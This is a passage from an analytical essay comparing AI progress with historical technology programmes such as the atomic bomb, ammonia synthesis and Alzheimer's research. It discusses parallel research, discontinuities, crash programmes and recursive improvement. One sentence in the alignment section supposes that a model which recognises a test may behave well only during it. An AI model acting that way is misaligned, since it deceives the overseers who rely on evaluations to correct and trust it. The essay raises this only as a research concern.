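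Additional companies speed up the field only as far as they do different work or do the same work better. Dasgupta and Maskin's model predicts that rivals will choose projects that are too similar, and the little public evidence about AI companies is consistent with this. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the essential ingredients for AGI are Transformers, large-scale pretraining and reasoning, and that companies already have them all. The Decoder reports that the big laboratories favour language models, while a growing number of researchers consider these models a dead end and want new designs.

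Anthropic's cuts to METR's report are indirect evidence that AI developers are building similar systems. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and that information could help them only if their systems were much like Anthropic's. The secrecy also adds to the stepping-on-toes effect across the industry, because rivals have to rediscover what Anthropic already knows.

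Having several AI companies, even similar ones, protects the field against one company's mistakes, because the best available model comes from whichever company is ahead. OpenAI apparently spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, but its rivals kept improving their models in the meantime.

Companies working in parallel on similar designs give the field little protection against a mistake they all share. If language models turn out to lack something that their current training can't provide, all the leading companies may get stuck at about the same point. A smaller company with a different design would then be worth more to the field than another large one with the usual design. Nobody outside the companies can say how likely this is, partly because they don't publish enough to measure how much their work overlaps.

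### Does alignment research add up?

Some researchers argue that adding people speeds up alignment research especially little. In their experience, a talented newcomer usually starts a new approach instead of helping to finish an existing one, so quadrupling the number of researchers doesn't cut the time needed to a quarter. Others reply that the field needs many separate approaches because nobody knows which will work.

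How much time parallel research saves depends on why each approach takes so long, because adding approaches shortens only the part of the wait that depends on chance. Suppose an approach takes 30 years on average. If every approach takes exactly 30 years, starting ten at once saves no time. If each has the same small chance of succeeding in any year, independently of the others, the first of ten succeeds after three years on average. Real research may fall in between. If each approach needs 20 years of work and then an average of ten more years that depend on chance, running ten reduces the average wait from 30 years to 21.

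Alignment researchers may be pursuing few approaches in parallel so far. The forum post *PSA*, whose authors both work on AI safety, says that not much research is unarguably a direct attempt to align superintelligent AI. If there are few approaches, the next few added would be the most valuable. In the pure-chance case, a second approach saves 15 years, while a tenth saves only four months.

OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will work on alignment too, but says it can't assume that alignment will keep pace with capabilities. Agents could produce many more proposals, but the proposals would be hard to check. No equivalent of Lean can verify that a model is pursuing the right goals, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. If the check is weak and few proposals are correct, most of those that pass could be wrong.

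## What do the historical cases imply for the pace of AI progress?

Forecasters have used the history of technology to argue both that AI will change the world suddenly and that the change will take decades. They cite the usual course of a new technology, sudden jumps, crash programmes and the slow spread of earlier inventions.

### How new technologies usually develop

Korzekwa (2022) wrote *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* for AI Impacts, a group that studies what past technologies suggest about AI. The paper describes four patterns. The first version of a technology is almost always of little practical value, but the technology then improves quickly. Lesser-known advances usually come shortly before the first version, and experts disagree about which methods will work until somebody succeeds. The first laser, for example, made a spot too dim to photograph for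 publication. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but about every six months for more than 15 years after the laser arrived in 1960.

The atomic bomb is the clearest exception. Its designers had to produce a usable weapon quickly from very scarce material, so they solved many practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa inferred that a multibillion-dollar AI project might likewise produce a first version that is already dangerous.

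Korzekwa estimated a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the patterns is mostly wrong. The sample favoured technologies that people had suggested as examples of sudden jumps. Computer chips don't fit the second pattern, because they improved at a steady rate through several changes of technology. Some of the dates are also wrong. Korzekwa dates Haber's ammonia process to 1920, after two rival processes of 1910 and 1912, but Haber had made ammonia by 1909 and BASF opened its factory in 1913.

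Language models have fitted the patterns fairly well. OpenAI's GPT-2 could write plausible paragraphs in 2019, but people found few practical uses for it. ChatGPT followed less than four years later. The lesser-known forerunners included neural translation, which Google began using in 2016, and the Transformer of 2017. Experts disagreed, and still disagree, about how far larger models of the same kind could go. Whether improvement sped up depends on the measure, because the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed for almost three years while their capability scores rose substantially.

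Critics reply that anyone can find such patterns by choosing the right measure and starting date. For example, the steam engine can be dated to Newcomen in 1712 or to the steam-driven toys of antiquity, and ChatGPT can be treated as the first useful chatbot of its kind or as a late version of a model from 2018. The objection is fair for the second and third patterns, which are vague about how much progress counts as fast.

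The pattern of weak first versions is more useful, because we can plausibly explain both the pattern and its exceptions. Inventors show crude prototypes when another attempt is cheap, as it was with lasers. They try to get everything right the first time when an attempt uses up scarce resources, as the atomic bomb did with most of the world's enriched uranium. AI developers can try a new method cheaply in a small model, so it will probably look weak at first. A very large training run is expensive, but they can remove many of the problems beforehand. For example, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The first model of a new size may therefore be useful as soon as it appears.

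### Sudden jumps

AI Impacts also tried to measure how often technologies improve abruptly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers last updated substantially in 2020, expresses a jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new record − last record) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since last record.

If the record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 is 200 ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years ahead of the trend. For exponential trends, the researchers compared growth rates instead.

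AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress, but judged that only 20 stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Ten events caused clear jumps of more than a century's worth, and 12 of the trends (32%) contained at least one of these. Since AI Impacts picked trends it expected to contain jumps, 32% is more like an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies (24%). If only a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter test, the share would be 8%.

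Many of the jumps were in things people did not care much about. In Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, trends in the features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, and all other trends averaged 0.7. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, but its owners never filled its holds. Training compute is a feature of this kind, and a rich sponsor could make it jump without a similar jump in what the model can do.

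Steady progress can also cause a jump when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes improved gradually after 1903, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When one did so in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liners. Small, steady improvements in the reliability of AI agents may likewise look sudden to users. If an agent has to complete 100 steps without a mistake and gets each step right 98% of the time, it finishes 13% of its tasks. At 99.5% it finishes 61%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%.

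The atomic bomb was the most important jump in the study. Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) reports that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT by weight. The best explosive was 4,500 times as effective as TNT in 1945, and 5 million times by 1960. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the first jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

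Grace lists four features of the bomb that may explain this. It used a new source of energy, it received an enormous investment, it needed a minimum amount of material to work, and physicists did not realise it was possible until it was already worth a huge effort. As AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out, the Americans tried to build one almost as soon as they knew they could. Nobody had spent the previous decades building weaker versions. AI companies have built weaker systems first, raising their spending step by step, which leaves less room for a similar jump.

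The bomb was also much less of a jump in cost. AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, while TNT cost about $10,500 per ton. The figure for TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, so the true costs may have been closer. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* calculates that nuclear bombing cost about as much as firebombing during the war and a tenth as much by 1950. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the jump in cost was smaller because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and usually find plenty of small ones, which tends to make progress smoother.

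AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate in its two AI trends, computer chess and image recognition. The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss would not qualify either. By METR's figures, loss fell by about 0.117 in the nine months to November 2026, which would have taken 5.3 years at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year. The models were therefore about four and a half years ahead of the old trend.

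But AI Impacts' threshold is a poor test for a technology that is already improving very fast. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a jump of ten years means a run

4¹⁰ ≈ 1 million

times as large as the last one. A jump of two years in AI could matter more than a jump of a century in the length of bridges. The study is reassuring about the chance of a leap like the one in explosives, but it says little about whether AI could improve too fast for governments to respond.

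### Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project

A government might deliberately cause a jump by spending far more than the trend. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that officials in Washington would start asking in about 2026 or 2027 whether they needed a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China made such a project its top recommendation. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Others wanted the government involved for security reasons. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claimed that Chinese agents had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI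 companies.

The programme the US government has actually set up is for using AI, not for building AGI. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. In July 2026 it chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to Stan (2026) in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. These projects have many different goals, so they are not parallel search in the strict sense.

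The Genesis Mission's budget is also much smaller. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, reports commitments of more than $5 billion from about 15 federal agencies and $2.5 billion from industry, partly in computing time. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee proposed at most $468 million for the mission's work. The government also hasn't taken over the AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, describes the administration as preferring to work with them rather than regulate them.

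Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how large a training run a government crash programme could carry out. They assumed that the government would pool private companies' chips and spend the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon programme did at its peak, about $122 billion or $244 billion a year. Three years of spending at the higher figure would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. A second estimate, based on projected chip sales, gave 3 × 10²⁹. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run when they wrote and two years ahead of the trend.

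The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could secure this much power, since companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. They were less sure how quickly the project could be done. Engineers usually scale up in stages, with trial runs to catch problems, and more money does little to shorten a sequence of trials. A war over Taiwan could also cut off the supply of chips.

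A single enormous run is less clearly the best use of the money now than it was in 2025, because Anthropic stayed at the frontier in 2026 with runs of fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ would be at least 2,000 times as large. If loss kept falling in proportion to compute^(−0.05), it would drop by about a third, which would be a very large improvement. But nobody has tested the rule close to that scale, and a developer might gain more by using the same compute for experiments and reinforcement learning.

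Public money can also add less now than it could in 1942. In about 2019, Martin and Halina noted in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that no AI project had funding close to the Manhattan Project's $30 billion in modern money. This is no longer a good objection to the comparison, since Berg and Ho found that even spending on Apollo's scale would roughly match what American companies were already on course to spend on AI chips. Much of the gain from a public project would therefore come from pooling existing chips, which would give the largest project four or five times as much compute and bring scaling forward by about a year.

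Pooling would have a downside, though. The Manhattan Project had one sponsor but pursued several routes. A single AI project built around one giant run might have only one sponsor and one route, and the field would then lose the protection it had when OpenAI struggled with pretraining and its rivals kept going.

Martin and Halina also objected that AGI is too vague a goal. Everyone at the first bomb test knew the bomb had worked, but people do not agree on how they would recognise AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025) preferred the Apollo programme as a model because it involved more of society, but Apollo had an even clearer goal than the bomb. Companies have improved their models despite this vagueness, because they can aim for lower loss, higher scores or more customers. The vagueness would matter more to a government, which would have to decide when to stop and whether it had won.

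### Races against rivals who were not racing

Arguments for a crash programme usually depend on there being a rival. A White House website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says that the United States is in a race and intends to win it. Some people who study the risks of AI warn that Americans have twice believed they were in such a race when the other side was barely competing.

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb thought they were racing Germany, which had decided in 1942 not to pursue a full-scale bomb project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist who left for that reason, so a project can evidently continue after its original reason has disappeared.

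The second case is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, worked long hours on how to survive a surprise attack. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, while the United States had about forty. Ellsberg later wrote that he and his colleagues had been working on the wrong problem and had made the world less safe.

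The false alarm can explain why the United States built so many missiles much better than why it invented them. Atlas first flew in June 1957, five months before the government report that did most to spread fear of a gap. American intelligence has also underestimated Soviet progress. Officials expected the Soviet Union to need far longer than the four years it took to build an atomic bomb after the war.

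Both kinds of mistake are reasons to find out what a rival is doing before starting a crash programme. This may be easier for AI than it was for the bomb, because satellites can spot data centres and power stations. Gains from running better algorithms on chips the rival already had would be harder to detect.

### Slow adoption

Other writers expect AI to have a gradual effect because people took so long to adopt earlier inventions. In a 2024 essay for Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford expects the transition to AI to take decades. He points out that factories did not use steam engines widely until more than fifty years after Newcomen's first one. Steamships and locomotives took about a century, and farmers were still ploughing with horses after two centuries. Railways at first increased the number of horses, because goods still had to get from the station to the customer. Electric motors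 took about fifty years to transform factories, since owners had to rearrange their buildings to give each machine its own motor.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument in 2025, calling AI a "normal technology". They distinguished between inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to change how they work. The last step is slow no matter how good the method is, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

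People have started using AI far faster than they bought steam engines. They already had phones and computers. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, less than three years after its launch. But reorganising work around a tool is a bigger step than trying it. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

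AI developers are the most important users for the pace of AI progress, and they have adopted AI quickly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents overtook its research staff in hours worked, and the company did not have to rebuild a factory or persuade a regulator to use them. Models could therefore improve rapidly even while hospitals and law firms adopt them slowly.

Slow adoption could indirectly slow AI progress. Developers need money for chips, and if customers take decades to change how they work, revenue may not keep up with the cost of research. Unlike fusion researchers, AI companies have products to sell along the way, but they are also spending much more.

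### AI compared with earlier programmes

The earlier programmes differed from AI in ways that affect how much extra money or additional routes would help. The table compares them on five points.

| | AI in 2026 | Atomic bomb | BASF's ammonia | Alzheimer's drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | For tasks with checkable answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known theory | Little | Mostly | For yields, not for catalysts | Little |
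| Cheap tests | For many capabilities | Few | Yes | No |
| Independent routes | Few among the leading companies | Yes | Many catalysts | Fewer than it seemed |
| Helps to build its successor | Yes | Hardly | No | No |

Martin and Halina thought a crash programme in AI would be a risky investment because nobody knew the principles of intelligence, whereas the bomb's designers started from well-understood physics. They overstated the contrast, since the bomb project still had to discover how plutonium and implosion behaved. Later events also count against their view, because private companies made roughly the investment they warned about, still without a theory of intelligence, and capabilities improved enormously. The developers did have empirical rules for how loss falls as compute and data increase. So far, the lack of a theory has held back AI's capabilities much less than it held back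 drugs for Alzheimer's.

The likely reason is that AI developers, like Mittasch's team at BASF, have cheap tests, which the makers of Alzheimer's drugs lack. This advantage shrinks when developers are trying to improve a quality that appears only in large models or over long projects. It is smallest for alignment, where results are so hard to check that the work resembles Alzheimer's research more than the search for an ammonia catalyst.

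A weaker point for AI is how few independent approaches it has. Nearly all the leading companies build large language models, so they could all get stuck on the same problem, as the makers of Alzheimer's drugs may have done. There is no sign of a shared limit so far, but there would be little warning of one because the companies' approaches are similar.

The last point has only weak precedents. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have used computers to design new chips for decades. Chips improved very quickly, but their progress did not keep accelerating. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that each doubling in the density of chips took about 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. Better design tools apparently offset only part of the growing difficulty. However, those computers mostly carried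 out calculations that engineers had specified, while AI agents now write code, run experiments and sometimes suggest what to try next.

Grace notes that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are often really about this kind of feedback. In a pile of uranium, each splitting atom can set off others, and the pile goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as more fuel goes in. Suppose that each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce k further improvements of the same size. If k stays below 1, one improvement eventually leads to a total of

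1 ÷ (1 − k).

That is 2 improvements if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the process continues until something runs out, such as chips or useful ideas.

Nobody has measured k for AI. The doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic shows that AI already helps a lot with AI research, but the doubling could be a one-time increase or the start of a longer acceleration. We can't tell which from past technologies, because none of them did so much of the research needed to improve them.
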